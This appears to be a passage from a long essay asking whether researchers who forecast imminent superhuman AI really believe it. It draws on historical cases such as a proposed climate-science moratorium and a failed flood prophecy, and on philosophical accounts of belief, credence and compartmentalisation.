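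The three authors considered whether climate scientists should continue as before and hope that the next report or summit would work, or put more effort into social science and campaigning. They rejected both options because decades of experience gave no sign that either would bring change fast enough. They proposed instead that, until governments act, scientists stop research that merely documents warming and failed adaptation, and refuse to take part in a seventh IPCC assessment. Glavovic was a lead author for the sixth. The authors called this moratorium unpalatable, but thought it would expose the breach of an unwritten contract in which society pays for science and uses it for the public good.

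A critic in *The tragedy of climate change science?*, a discussion on the Center for Inquiry forum, sympathised with the frustration but denied that any such contract existed. He cited the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who says that the public pays for research and scientists supply the results, but policymakers have no obligation to make the decisions scientists would like.

Even if governments had broken a contract, the moratorium might not have made them keep it. A strike works when the employer needs the labour, but governments that did too little after five assessments might not have missed a seventh, and those that disliked the findings might have welcomed the halt. Glavovic and colleagues dismissed the alternatives for lack of evidence that they would succeed, but their only evidence for their own proposal was that some governments had acted quickly on scientific advice about Covid-19.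 Their claim that another study documenting the problem would change little was stronger. By Bostrom's measure, getting a result earlier adds no value if nobody acts on it.

The moratorium did not take hold, and the IPCC began its seventh assessment in 2023.

### How much climate researchers fly

Climate researchers can also act on their beliefs in smaller ways, such as flying less. For *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (2020), Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues emailed about 10,000 academics at 30 universities in August 2017, along with members of an environmental science network, and received 1,408 replies. They compared 219 people for whom climate change or sustainability was a major part of their work with about 830 whose work did not involve it.

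Climate researchers typically took about five work flights a year, compared with four for other researchers, and both groups took about three personal flights. Climate researchers did more fieldwork, but that explained only some of the difference. Seniority was one of the strongest predictors of flying. Whitmarsh says in the University of Bath's *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers, first global study suggests* that climate professors flew more than any other group. Researchers' level of worry about the climate did not predict how often they flew for work, after allowing for job, location, family and other factors.

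But their concern did affect some of their choices. In the previous year, 29% of the climate group had skipped a work event because of the emissions, compared with 5% of the others. They were also more likely to have travelled another way for that reason (38% against 17%) and to have paid at least occasionally to offset the emissions from their flights (44% against 26%). Axios' *Climate scientists are frequent flyers* (2020) adds that they were less likely to fly long distances for leisure.

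These results fit together if climate researchers have more reasons to travel. Suppose a climate professor would normally fly to seven meetings a year but skips two because of the emissions, while a historian has four and attends them all. The climate professor has given up two trips but still takes five, one more than the historian. The total number of flights doesn't show how much a person has given up, although critics call it hypocrisy when climate researchers fly more.

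The figures are approximate. Only 14% of those contacted replied, more than 60% of respondents lived in the Netherlands or Britain, and the survey predates the spread of video meetings during the pandemic. An older survey, which had no comparison group, gave a lower number. According to Climate Home News, 78% of 79 members of the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, flew in 2012, with an average of 2.3 flights each.

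In a second study, Whitmarsh and colleagues gave 362 researchers different texts to read. Information about the damage done by flying made them more willing to fly less and to support workplace rules on flying, especially if they already cared about the environment. But the study measured intentions, and in the first survey researchers' attitudes were only weakly related to what they did. One person's flight makes almost no difference to the climate, while missing a conference may damage a career, so each researcher gives up less under a rule that applies to the whole department than by acting alone.

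### The flood that did not come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials were sending messages through her handwriting. She said they had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Some followers left jobs or studies, broke with friends, and gave away money and possessions. Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, lost his job that December for promoting her teachings too aggressively.

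The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter had secretly joined the group, along with several paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the most committed believers kept their faith when neither saucers nor flood appeared, provided they had other believers around them. Early that morning, Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the psychologists, members who had avoided publicity then urgently sought it, because winning converts would ease the conflict between what they believed and what they had seen. The book became a classic account of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash.

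*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025), which draws on Festinger's newly unsealed papers, argues that most of this account is wrong. The group had sought converts well before December. Laughead had published the prophecy in a UFO magazine in September and promised a book, and Martin had clashed with the police over her work with high-school students. After the prophecy failed, the group broke up. In 1955 Martin told another magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. Her followers later compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy or the message that replaced it.

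The researchers had also influenced the events they were supposed to observe. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned, and Martin wrote the message calling off the flood only after that.

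Laughead's words are the best evidence in the story that people who have given up a lot find it harder to change their minds. But he was answering a man he took for a spiritual authority, who was pleading for reassurance, so his words are weaker evidence of what he would have believed if left alone.

The historian Aaron Gulyas, quoted in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on the search for converts. He says Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs in general, and that a flawed study does not refute the idea of cognitive dissonance. Kelly accepts that they went on believing in extraterrestrials but counts only belief in this prophecy as relevant. Kelly is right about what the book set out to show, but a failed prediction is weak evidence against a wider belief that never depended on it. By May 1955 the Laugheads were waiting for another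 saucer, this time relying on a different psychic.

Kelly's case is strongest on the earlier recruiting and on Riecken's conduct, which the researchers' own notes document. It is weaker on what ordinary members privately believed, since most are unidentified and he often has to infer loss of faith from silence. He also cites studies of other groups whose prophecies failed. A Baha'i group shrank and became less enthusiastic, and Jehovah's Witnesses made less effort to win converts.

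The Laugheads sold their home in Michigan, and a court took custody of their youngest daughter after someone accused Charles of insanity. By the reasoning Kaufman applied to his retirement savings, followers should have kept their jobs and money even if they were 99% sure of the flood. They would have no use for either aboard a saucer, but would need both if the saucer didn't come. Giving them up would have made sense only if followers believed the rescuers demanded it.

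### Comparing the cases

| Case | Evidence of the danger | Useful task | Could they go back? | Together or alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grothendieck | Real dangers, with no date | None that used his mathematics | Partly | With a small group, while most colleagues carried on |
| Wartime physicists | Strong for the war, mistaken about a German bomb | Radar and the atomic bomb | Mostly | Together, in large laboratories |
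| Climate moratorium | Strong | Pressing governments, with no proof that a halt would help | Yes, apart from missed observations | Needed most researchers to join, and they didn't |
| Martin's followers | Only Martin's messages and those of other psychics | None | Often not | Together, in a small group |

Good evidence of danger did not by itself give people something useful to do. Climate researchers knew far more about the threat than the physicists of 1940 knew about a German bomb, yet the physicists had the clearer task. This gives the chemist a reason to look for a particular job before she resigns, and to be wary of leaving first and working out later how to help. Grothendieck had a plan of this kind, in biology, and dropped it almost at once.

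Whether a researcher needs others to join her depends on what she plans to do. A physicist who joined a radar laboratory contributed something even if his old colleagues didn't join. A climate scientist who refused to work on an IPCC report would have been replaced, so the moratorium could work only if nearly everyone took part. Other people's agreement can also mislead. Martin was impressed that strangers kept finding their way to her group, and she took two of them as independent confirmation of her messages, but both were paid observers. A researcher whose friends all expect a singularity should likewise ask how many of them reached that view independently.

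The physicists' experience also suggests keeping the option to return. If the danger turns out to be distant, a researcher who took leave from a university post, as Tsimerman did, loses much less than one who resigned. But a researcher who is formally able to return may still not do so. Grothendieck held a professorship for fifteen years after his break and never again led his field.

Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. The physicists had the best combination, so their success could be due to the task, the money, the people around them or the obvious reality of the war. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, and the table covers at most four. The outcomes are also a poor guide to whether the decisions were sensible. No nuclear war followed Grothendieck's warnings, but a danger with a 20% chance of happening usually doesn't happen. The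 physicists who feared a German bomb were wrong, but they had good reason to fear it.

All four cases are also well known, which makes them unrepresentative. Hardly anyone would remember Survivre if its founder had been an average mathematician. A biologist who gave up her work in 1962 for fear of nuclear war and returned to the laboratory by 1964 would probably have left no trace, nor would one who had the same fear but kept working. Studies of failed prophecies have a similar problem because, as Kelly argues elsewhere, groups that survive are easier to find than groups that vanish.

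None of these people expected the upheaval to do their old work for them. The physicists assumed that cosmic rays would still need studying after the war, and Grothendieck didn't think an ecological crisis would advance his mathematics. Their experience can help a researcher who is thinking of leaving her work because something else is urgent, but it is almost no help in deciding what to do if machines are about to make her results easy to get.

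## If someone professes the belief and carries on as before, do they really believe it?

Charles Laughead lost his job over the flood predicted for 1954, so few people doubt that he believed in it. It is harder to tell what someone believes when their life goes on as before. Suppose a professor of materials science sincerely tells colleagues that there is a 70% chance of superhuman AI within five years, and in the same week applies for a grant for a ten-year project. Whether he believes his own figure depends partly on facts about him that we can't learn from the application, and partly on what it means to believe something, which philosophers dispute.

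### Belief as readiness to act

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, argued in the 1920s that a degree of belief is roughly the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. In "Truth and Probability" he imagined himself at a crossroads, fairly sure which road was right, with somebody he could ask some distance away across the fields. The surer he was, the less far he would walk to check. Say the right road is better than the wrong one by an amount g, and he gives his choice a probability of p. Asking would then gain him (1 − p) × g on average. If the longest walk he would accept costs him c, that cost just equals the gain, so

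p = 1 − c/g.

So either the professor's credence is lower than he said, or the grant is worth applying for even at 70%. If his 70% reflects the same chance every year, he can expect about 3.8 of the ten years to pass before the machines arrive. With one chance in four of winning, applying gains him 0.25 × 3.8 = 0.95 years of funded work on average, for perhaps a month of writing. A colleague who expects no singularity would gain 2.5 years for the same month, so both should apply. If avoiding a month of writing is worth as much to the professor as a month of funded research, applying stops being worthwhile only if he expects the machines within about four months.

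That assumes the project produces something useful every year. If it produces nothing until the tenth year, he has only a 9% chance of reaching that year before the singularity, and like the chemist he should break the work into smaller parts. So the design of the project is better evidence of his credence than the fact that he applied.

The funder could learn more by offering him a choice of terms, similar to Ramsey's walk across the fields. Suppose he can accept a smaller grant in return for the right to spend the remaining money on something else if the machines arrive. If that right is worth 20% of the grant to him when they arrive within five years, and nothing otherwise, then with a credence of 70% he should accept any cut up to 0.7 × 20 = 14%. Someone whose credence was really 20% would refuse a cut of more than 4%.

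Ramsey thought bets were a sound but inexact way to measure belief, because money matters less to people who have plenty of it and some people like or dislike gambling. To be sure that any payout would be useful, the professor could bet on something that ought to happen on the way to the singularity, such as AI designing and testing a new alloy without human help by the end of 2027, though that would test only a related belief.

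In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 note, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of his own theory and treated probabilities as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this reading, the professor's credence is whatever number fits his choices and values, so he can't find it by looking inward for a feeling of a certain strength. But a single choice fits many combinations of credence and values. If he carries on as before, he may think an imminent singularity is 70% likely and care a lot about keeping his postdocs employed, or think it is 20% likely and care only about the research.

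### When words and habits disagree

Perhaps no single degree of belief fits everything done by someone who professes the belief. Eric Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, treats belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, speak, reason and feel in certain ways. In one of his examples, Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is closing for a month, and he realises at once that he needs another route. Yet he drives towards the bridge on each of the next two days. He allows no extra time for the journey, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although the new route would take him right past the shop.

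Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. He compares this to asking whether a computer is stable if it tends to crash after printing. The answer can be yes for a child who wants to play games on a plane and no for a friend who wants to print a dissertation, but a careful answer describes when it crashes. Likewise, a conference organiser who needs a speaker to argue that the singularity is near can safely say that the professor believes it, while a student who wonders whether the professor will plan the laboratory around it may have to say that he doesn't.

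Someone can hold a belief and still act in ways that don't seem to fit it. Schwitzgebel borrows an example from Gilbert Ryle, who wrote that someone who believes the ice is thin will tend to skate warily and warn others. A skater who would enjoy seeing the others fall in may believe the ice is thin and say nothing. Likewise, if the professor applied to keep his staff employed, his application doesn't show that he doubts the 70%. But such excuses need limits, or they could be used to defend any claim about what someone believes. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation about how believers tend to act useless.

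A mixed case is also harder to spot when someone holds the belief at 70%. Ben has no reason to drive towards a bridge he knows is closed, but the professor gives a 30% chance to five years without superhuman AI and has to prepare for that too, so his behaviour should look mixed. The evidence against him is behaviour that makes no sense for someone with his aims and a 70% credence, such as promising a student a job in year eight without mentioning any doubt, or turning down the right to redirect the money when accepting it has almost no downside. If he does a lot of this while arguing sincerely for his forecast, Schwitzgebel's verdict seems right, and further observation would add detail without giving a yes-or-no answer to whether he believes it.

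Other philosophers want a definite answer. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne rejects the view that people whose words and behaviour conflict believe what they say. Supporters of that view argue that beliefs are intelligent states, and that only states involved in language and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to qualify. If they are right, the professor believes his 70% as long as he is sincere, and watching him fill in forms can't show otherwise. Schwitzgebel also opposes the view in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, arguing that people should care most about how someone acts in and reacts to the world as a whole. That argument is persuasive for a student choosing a supervisor, but less so for a journalist collecting forecasts, who wants the professor's considered judgment and doesn't mind how he runs his laboratory.

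David Hunter takes the opposite view of some such cases, that people believe what they act on even when they judge it false. The professor would then believe that the decade will be ordinary, but disown that belief. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves out how a person reasons and which side he takes in an argument, which are surely part of believing something.

### Automatic responses

Tamar Gendler takes considered judgment as the guide to what someone believes, and explains conflicting behaviour by a different mental state. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who step onto it believe that it will hold them, but many are frightened and some cling to the sides. Gendler calls the state behind this reaction an "alief", an automatic bundle of an appearance, a feeling and an urge to act. Here, these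 are roughly the look of a cliff, fear, and an impulse to get off. The surroundings trigger the alief, and it prompts behaviour directly, without needing to combine with a desire. Gendler also sets her watch five minutes fast, because seeing the later time hurries her even though she knows the real time.

Gendler distinguishes alief from doubt. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home with some misgiving is relieved when it doesn't rain, but a man who shrieks at slime in a horror film doesn't leave the cinema relieved that the slime stayed on the screen. She also distinguishes alief from forgetting. She once searched her bag for her wallet to put away some borrowed cash while telling the lender that she had left the wallet at home.

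The professor may well have an alief that next year will be like this year. The funder's email arrives every autumn, the forms look the same, and he reaches for last year's draft. That could explain why he opened the file, but it can't easily explain a month of budgeting, recruiting partners and justifying equipment for year seven, since all of that is deliberate. Gendler's own signs of belief are what a person endorses when asked, what they would bet on, what they infer, and what their behaviour as a whole points to. A finished grant application is evidence of the last kind. Alief would be a good explanation if he stopped as soon as someone asked him to think about the timetable, but not if he thought about it and then carried on.

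Schwitzgebel doubts that the mind divides so neatly. Habits can respond to evidence, as when he starts parking in a new place and immediately sets off from his office in the new direction without thinking about it. People's stated beliefs often resist evidence. The professor might now say 70% by reflex whenever the subject comes up. An alief can also make someone seem to believe more than she does. If a researcher lies awake after seeing a demonstration of a new model, that automatic response doesn't show that she gives the singularity a high probability.

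### Separate maps

Darrell Rowbottom, another philosopher Schwitzgebel discusses, suggests that in some of these cases the degree of belief changes with the situation. The professor would be 70% confident in the seminar room and much less confident at his desk. Schwitzgebel asks what such a person believes while mowing the lawn, when he is in neither situation.

The philosopher David Lewis (1982) draws an answer from his own experience in *Logic for Equivocators*. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he never believed all three together. His beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. When he put them together, he immediately changed his mind and decided that the street and the railway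 both ran northeast–southwest. He would have had both fragments even while mowing a lawn, whichever was in use.

Ramsey called belief a map by which people steer. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, prefers Seth Yalcin's version, in which people have an atlas and use different pages for different purposes. A person can even use two pages at once, as in an example Egan adapts from Robert Stalnaker, where a chess player plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop the idea into a decision theory that represents a single state of mind as a family of credence functions, each tied to a particular kind of choice. The professor might have a credence of 0.7 when someone asks him for a forecast and 0.1 when he draws up a project timetable. Neither would be his real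 credence, and their average would not describe anything he does.

A colleague could test this by asking the professor, while he is filling in year eight of the grant timetable, whether superhuman AI will exist by then. Egan tells of a friend whose television went off in a power cut, and who went upstairs to check his email on the computer instead. When the computer wouldn't start, he saw his mistake at once. If the professor reacts in the same way and rewrites the timetable, he had been relying on two separate sets of beliefs. If he calmly says that it probably will, and that the first four years are worth having anyway, he had a single set of beliefs that already took the grant into account.

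Fragments can explain too much. Egan reports Elga and Rayo's warning that if a theorist may add a new fragment for every act, the theory becomes a list of what the person does. So the explanation has to predict something. If the professor uses one set of beliefs for forecasts and another for long-term plans, he should also ignore the singularity when planning his mortgage and pension. If he has stopped paying into his pension because of AI but still wants the ten-year grant, a single fragment doesn't guide all his long-term plans, and he more likely has a particular reason for wanting the grant.

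Knowing that someone's beliefs are fragmented also doesn't help an onlooker decide whether to trust their words or their actions. The chess player shows better judgment in his moves than in what he says. But Egan's friend would have answered correctly if asked whether the computer needed electricity, so in his case words were the better guide.

### Knowing better and not doing it

The professor might believe the 70% in every situation, conclude that he ought to do something else, and apply anyway. Philosophers call this weakness of will. Socrates denied that anyone knowingly chooses the worse course, but Donald Davidson argued in 1970 that a person can judge another option better, all things considered, and still intentionally take the worse one. Richard Holton later proposed reserving the term for people who give up a resolution too easily. If the professor resolved in January to start no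 more long projects, then gave in and applied when the call for proposals came out, he was weak in both senses. He could be weak only in Davidson's sense if he never made a resolution.

In either case the belief is real, and the application is no reason to doubt it. A smoker who lights up after reading about lung cancer may still believe that smoking causes it.

Weakness of will could explain why the professor carries on, even though a month of paperwork is not the easy pleasure we usually associate with it. He may find the paperwork easier than telling six people that he is closing the laboratory. The explanation doesn't apply if he thinks that carrying on is best.

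Regret would be some evidence of weakness of will, though people also regret choices they still think were right. Better evidence would be an attempt to restrict his own choices, as smokers sometimes do by asking friends to hide their cigarettes. If the professor asked his head of department not to sign the form, that would show he believed his forecast and mistrusted himself, because someone who only professed the belief would have no reason to ask.

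### Professing a belief

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Belief* offers a less flattering explanation. It starts from Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing or throw flour into the air to reveal its shape, he says it is inaudible and flour passes straight through it. He knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so some part of him must expect an ordinary garage. Yudkowsky borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "belief in belief" for thinking that one ought to believe something, which is often easier than believing it. He adds that people rarely admit this to themselves and may only flinch from the thought of giving the belief up.

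A professor like this would also have excuses. He would say that he won't bet because money will be worthless, that he can't plan because nobody can know what will come, and that if next year's models are disappointing, the companies must be hiding the good ones. Each of these might be true. Bets on the singularity do pay badly, and companies do keep stronger models to themselves, so one excuse proves little. But he knows beforehand that every test will come out as if nothing unusual were going to happen, which shows that he doesn't really believe what he professes. He could show otherwise by naming some things he expects to see by next December and the results that would make him lower his figure.

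Neil Van Leeuwen argues in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014) that "belief" covers two attitudes. A factual belief guides action in every setting, supports a person's other assumptions, and tends to disappear when evidence contradicts it. Religious credence, his name for the other attitude rather than a probability, mostly guides behaviour in special settings. People feel that they ought to hold it, embroider it freely as they would not a factual belief, and may drop it when they lose respect for an authority. He cites research on the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their ancestors as present when there is a tomb to build or a dream to interpret, but in other contexts treat death as the complete end of a person. He also cites a study of people leaving cults, in which a conflict of values, such as deciding that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the last stage of doubt in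 71% of cases.

Van Leeuwen's *Between Fakers and Fanatics* (2015) explains that a person can in principle hold any claim, including one about AI, as either a factual belief or a religious credence. The forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR published its figures in November were treating the singularity as a factual matter. The professor's 70% would look more like religious credence if it stayed the same after that report and would stay the same after three years without progress, but would drop sharply if a writer he admires turned out to be a fraud. Dorothy Martin's followers don't fit either description well, because they took their belief from a special authority but acted on it everywhere, including at the bank.

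A review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, accepts that some religious people plausibly match his description. Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, argues that the difference lies in what people believe, not in their attitude to it. On this view, the professor may hold his forecast as he holds any other belief, and do little about it because a world with superhuman AI is so hard to picture.

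We can at least check whether he treats this 70% differently from other 70% chances. Suppose the university told him there was a 70% chance that it would demolish his building within five years. He would surely mention it in the application and ask what would happen to the equipment. If he does neither for the singularity, he is using the same number in two different ways, though we can't tell from this comparison whether that is due to his attitude or to the subject.

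### Near and far

The economist Robin Hanson has a theory about why such opinions affect practice so little. It builds on construal-level theory, in which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman propose that people think concretely about what is near and more abstractly about what is distant in time, space, social relation or likelihood. Hanson adds his own conjecture that near thinking evolved mainly to make practical decisions, and far thinking partly to make a good impression on others. The professor's forecast would then be a far opinion. He holds it sincerely, but it has served its purpose once he has stated it. The application is due on Friday, so he thinks about it in concrete, practical terms.

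The dates don't fit this very well, since the project ends later than the machines are likely to arrive. Hanson could answer that the project feels nearer because it involves familiar things such as salaries and furnaces. One could test this by making the singularity equally concrete and asking the professor to describe an ordinary Tuesday in his laboratory in 2031. If he can't do so without lowering his estimate from 70% to 20%, he never meant the 70% to guide his decisions.

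The psychology also has weaker support than it did when Hanson began writing about it in the late 2000s. In 2015 Courtney Soderberg and colleagues pooled the experiments on distance and abstraction and found a moderate average effect. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed them, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and concluded that the literature had substantially overestimated both the evidence and the size of the effects. People may still think more abstractly about remote things, but the experiments are weak support for a general theory of two modes of thought, and they did not test Hanson's further claim about making an impression.

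### What the gap proves to others

It is a fallacy to conclude that the singularity isn't near because even the professor doesn't act as if it were. This is often called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". His grant has no effect on how fast AI improves, just as climate researchers' flights don't make the atmosphere any less sensitive to carbon dioxide. If he has given reasons for his forecast, such as METR's measurements, a listener can check them without knowing how he lives.

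He may also have told his students not to plan ten years ahead. If so, they can fairly complain that he won't follow his own advice, but his conduct isn't evidence about the date of the singularity.

But many listeners can't assess his reasons and have only his number, so it matters to them whether he means it. People have motives for overstating a forecast, such as attracting attention or funding, or seeming ahead of the field, so it is fair to ask whether he acts as if the figure were lower.

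How far the grant supports that inference depends on how likely he would have been to apply in either case. Suppose a listener begins by thinking it equally likely that his real credence is 70% and that it is 20%. She thinks a professor like him would apply 95% of the time at 20%. At 70% he would still apply 80% of the time, because carrying on is often the best choice even for a believer. After hearing about the application, she should put the chance that he means his 70% at

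0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 46%.

That is only 4 points lower than before. Her best guess at his credence falls from 45% to 43%, and her own forecast should move by even less. She would learn much more if he refused to take a small cut in return for the right to redirect the money. If 10% of sincere professors would refuse, and 70% of those whose real credence is 20% would, the chance that he is sincere falls to one in eight.

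Weak evidence from many people can add up, but only if sincere believers would be less likely than insincere ones to carry on as before. Suppose twenty professors all say 70%, either all of them mean it or none do, and all twenty apply for ten-year grants. If each decides independently with the probabilities above, the chance that they mean it falls from 50% to about 3%. But if ten-year grants are so useful that sincere believers would also apply 95% of the time, even twenty applications are no evidence either way. A critic who points to a whole field carrying on as before therefore has to show that the believers in it had something better to do.

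Actions can also suggest a stronger belief than the one stated. A researcher who tells journalists the chance is 10%, for fear of sounding foolish, but has left a tenured post to work on AI safety may well think it higher. Critics rarely collect such cases, and they notice a professor's grant more readily than the pension he has stopped paying into. The most informative acts are easy to do and worthwhile only if the forecast is right. The professor could ask for the right to redirect the grant money, schedule the useful results for the first three years, or warn new students about what he expects. He could do any of these without giving up his work, so if he does believe the forecast, his reasons for carrying on don't explain why he would do none of them.

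## Is it rational to keep the belief in a separate compartment?

The professor might answer that he thinks hard about AI when somebody asks him for a forecast, but decided long ago not to let the forecast affect how he schedules his work. This is compartmentalisation, which means holding a belief without letting it affect other beliefs or decisions to which it is relevant. The LessWrong reference page *Compartmentalization* gives the example of a religious scientist who doesn't apply scientific thinking outside the lab.

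Much of the argument about whether compartmentalizing a belief can be rational took place on LessWrong and related blogs between 2009 and 2013, often with the singularity as the example. The two sides were sometimes discussing different things, because people use "compartmentalization" to mean an oversight, a deliberate policy or self-deception.

### Oversight, policy and self-deception

Kaj Sotala argued in *Compartmentalization as a passive phenomenon* (2010) that people seldom work to keep their beliefs apart and usually just never connect them. He had seen a quiz question about whether a pen dropped on the Moon would float away, float where it was or fall. He almost chose the second answer, because the Moon's gravity is weak and a pen is light, but then remembered that astronauts had walked there.

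Two students asked 30 people the question by telephone, and 47% answered correctly. The students asked the rest why the Apollo astronauts hadn't fallen off the Moon. About 20% of these people changed their answer, and about half replied that the astronauts wore heavy boots. Sotala admits that the survey was unscientific, and a commenter suspected that the wrong options had given people ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. Still, hardly anyone has a motive to deceive themselves about the Moon's gravity, so the most likely explanation is that people hadn't connected things they already knew.

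The professor may likewise never have compared his forecast with his timetable. In *Encapsulated Failures*, the philosopher Zoe Jenkin asks whether people are irrational, or merely excused, when they can't access reasons they already have. Her example is someone who knows of her own accomplishments in some settings but can't draw on them when judging her own worth. Whichever answer is right, the professor loses most of his excuse once a colleague points out the connection. If he replies on the spot that superhuman AI will surely still need materials scientists, though he has never thought about it before, he may be making up a reason to keep both his forecast and his timetable.

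A policy is different because the person sees the connection and decides that the belief will not affect certain choices. A judge who hears inadmissible evidence may privately conclude that the defendant is guilty and still disregard that evidence in the verdict, since courts do better over many trials if judges follow this rule. The professor could still believe the 70% estimate but resolve not to rearrange his career because of any argument he has known for less than a year.

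Self-deception is harder to recognise in oneself. In a September 2010 essay on compartmentalisation, Anna Salamon described how people learn to avoid uncomfortable thoughts, until they stay away from a whole subject. The professor might stop reading about AI because every article makes his grant look foolish. He would probably tell himself that he was not letting speculation distract him, which is also what someone with a sensible policy would say.

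### The case for connecting everything

Will Newsome's *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010) makes the boldest demand. It describes a person's beliefs as a network, and defines taking an idea seriously as updating one belief and then accurately and completely updating all the others to match, a process called belief propagation. For the professor, this would mean letting the 70% affect his pension, his advice to students and his choice of research problems as well as the grant.

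Newsome thought the average scientist keeps beliefs apart by default, and he listed the singularity, "especially timelines and planning", among the ideas people should take more seriously. He wrote that if he had been in Yudkowsky's place when Yudkowsky first read about the singularity, he would have thought it neat and gone off to study string theory. His examples of people who keep beliefs apart include statisticians who play the lottery, and AI researchers who accept that no God protects the universe but don't conclude that their own work could be dangerous.

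A note at the top of the post now says that Newsome no longer endorses it. But other people had already acted on the same idea. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser described reading I. J. Good's paragraph about the intelligence explosion. He felt that it followed directly from things he already believed and that he had failed to notice. He spent a week looking for counterarguments, accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely if science continued, and put his other projects aside for a month to read Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others. The organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then accepted him as a visiting fellow. He quit his job in Los Angeles, moved to Berkeley and soon joined the organisation's staff.

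Commenters asked how one paragraph could be strong enough evidence to change a life. One answered that the paragraph pointed out a contradiction in what Muehlhauser already thought, rather than providing evidence, and that an honest person who has seen a contradiction can't go back to ignoring it. That is a good answer, but it doesn't show that a week was long enough to look for mistakes. If another month with the best critics had a 10% chance of revealing a fatal flaw and saving him five wasted years, it would have saved him six months on average. He did spend another month reading, but mostly people who agreed with the conclusion.

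Salamon made a more practical argument. She said that people often pursue a goal long after it has stopped serving its original purpose, because they don't reconsider the goal when they learn something that affects that purpose. The professor may have designed a ten-year programme so that his laboratory would dominate its field in 2036. If he no longer expects the field to exist in that form, he could spend the decade working towards something he doesn't want.

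### Losing whatever happens

Philosophers have a formal argument against treating the same event as likely in one setting and unlikely in another. It goes back to a passing remark by Ramsey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a person who has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is false, so she spends $1.02 and gets back $1 whether or not the statement is true.

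Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general theorem that if someone's betting odds break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. By a converse theorem, no finite set of bets at those odds can do this if the odds obey those laws.

Suppose the professor uses 70% when he forecasts and 10% when he draws up budgets. In spring, just after making his forecast, he pays a furnace supplier $60,000 for a clause that saves the laboratory $100,000 if superhuman AI arrives within five years, and nothing otherwise. At 70% the clause is worth $70,000 to him, more than he pays for it. In autumn, while he is working on the budget, the supplier offers him $20,000 to cancel the clause. At 10% it is worth only $10,000 to him, so he accepts. He has lost $40,000 whether or not superhuman AI arrives.

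He could avoid the loss by refusing to trade, and he may never meet a supplier who makes both offers. The encyclopedia adds that an inconsistent person could just as easily end up with a guaranteed gain, if someone made the opposite trades with them. The theorem alone therefore doesn't prove that inconsistency is irrational. But the professor can waste money without anyone trying to exploit him. If he pays $60,000 for protection in one contract and turns down the same protection for $20,000 in another, he spends $40,000 more than he needed to.

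This argument counts against having two credences, but not against a policy like the judge's, which leaves the credence alone and limits what a person does with it. Consistent beliefs can also be false. A follower of Dorothy Martin who was 99% sure of the flood, and bet accordingly on everything, would have been safe from a Dutch book but wrong about the flood. Physicists keep both general relativity and quantum mechanics, though nobody has fully reconciled them, because each predicts so well in its own domain. Dropping one for consistency would leave them with worse beliefs.

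### Compartments as a safety mechanism

A commenter on Newsome's post compared the mind to a warship, which has compartments so that one hole doesn't sink it. His example of a mind without them was *Darwin's Black Box*, in which a professional biochemist argues that gradual evolution could not have produced the molecular machinery of life. The commenter, a layman, thought he could refute every argument in the book within five minutes. He blamed the error on the author's religion and said that a scientist who had kept his faith out of his work would have avoided it. He added that almost every intelligent person holds at least one idea that would do damage if they took it seriously, and he considered the singularity one of the most harmful.

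One reply was that a ship's compartments are a bad design if small holes are common and the crew never mends a hole that floods only one compartment. In the same way, a belief that a person never tests against anything else can stay wrong for life. Another reply was that the biochemist let his faith affect his biology but didn't let his biology affect his faith. Charles Laughead made a similar mistake when he acted on the prophecy of the flood. If he had compared it with everything else he knew about prophecies, his credence would have collapsed before he lost his job.

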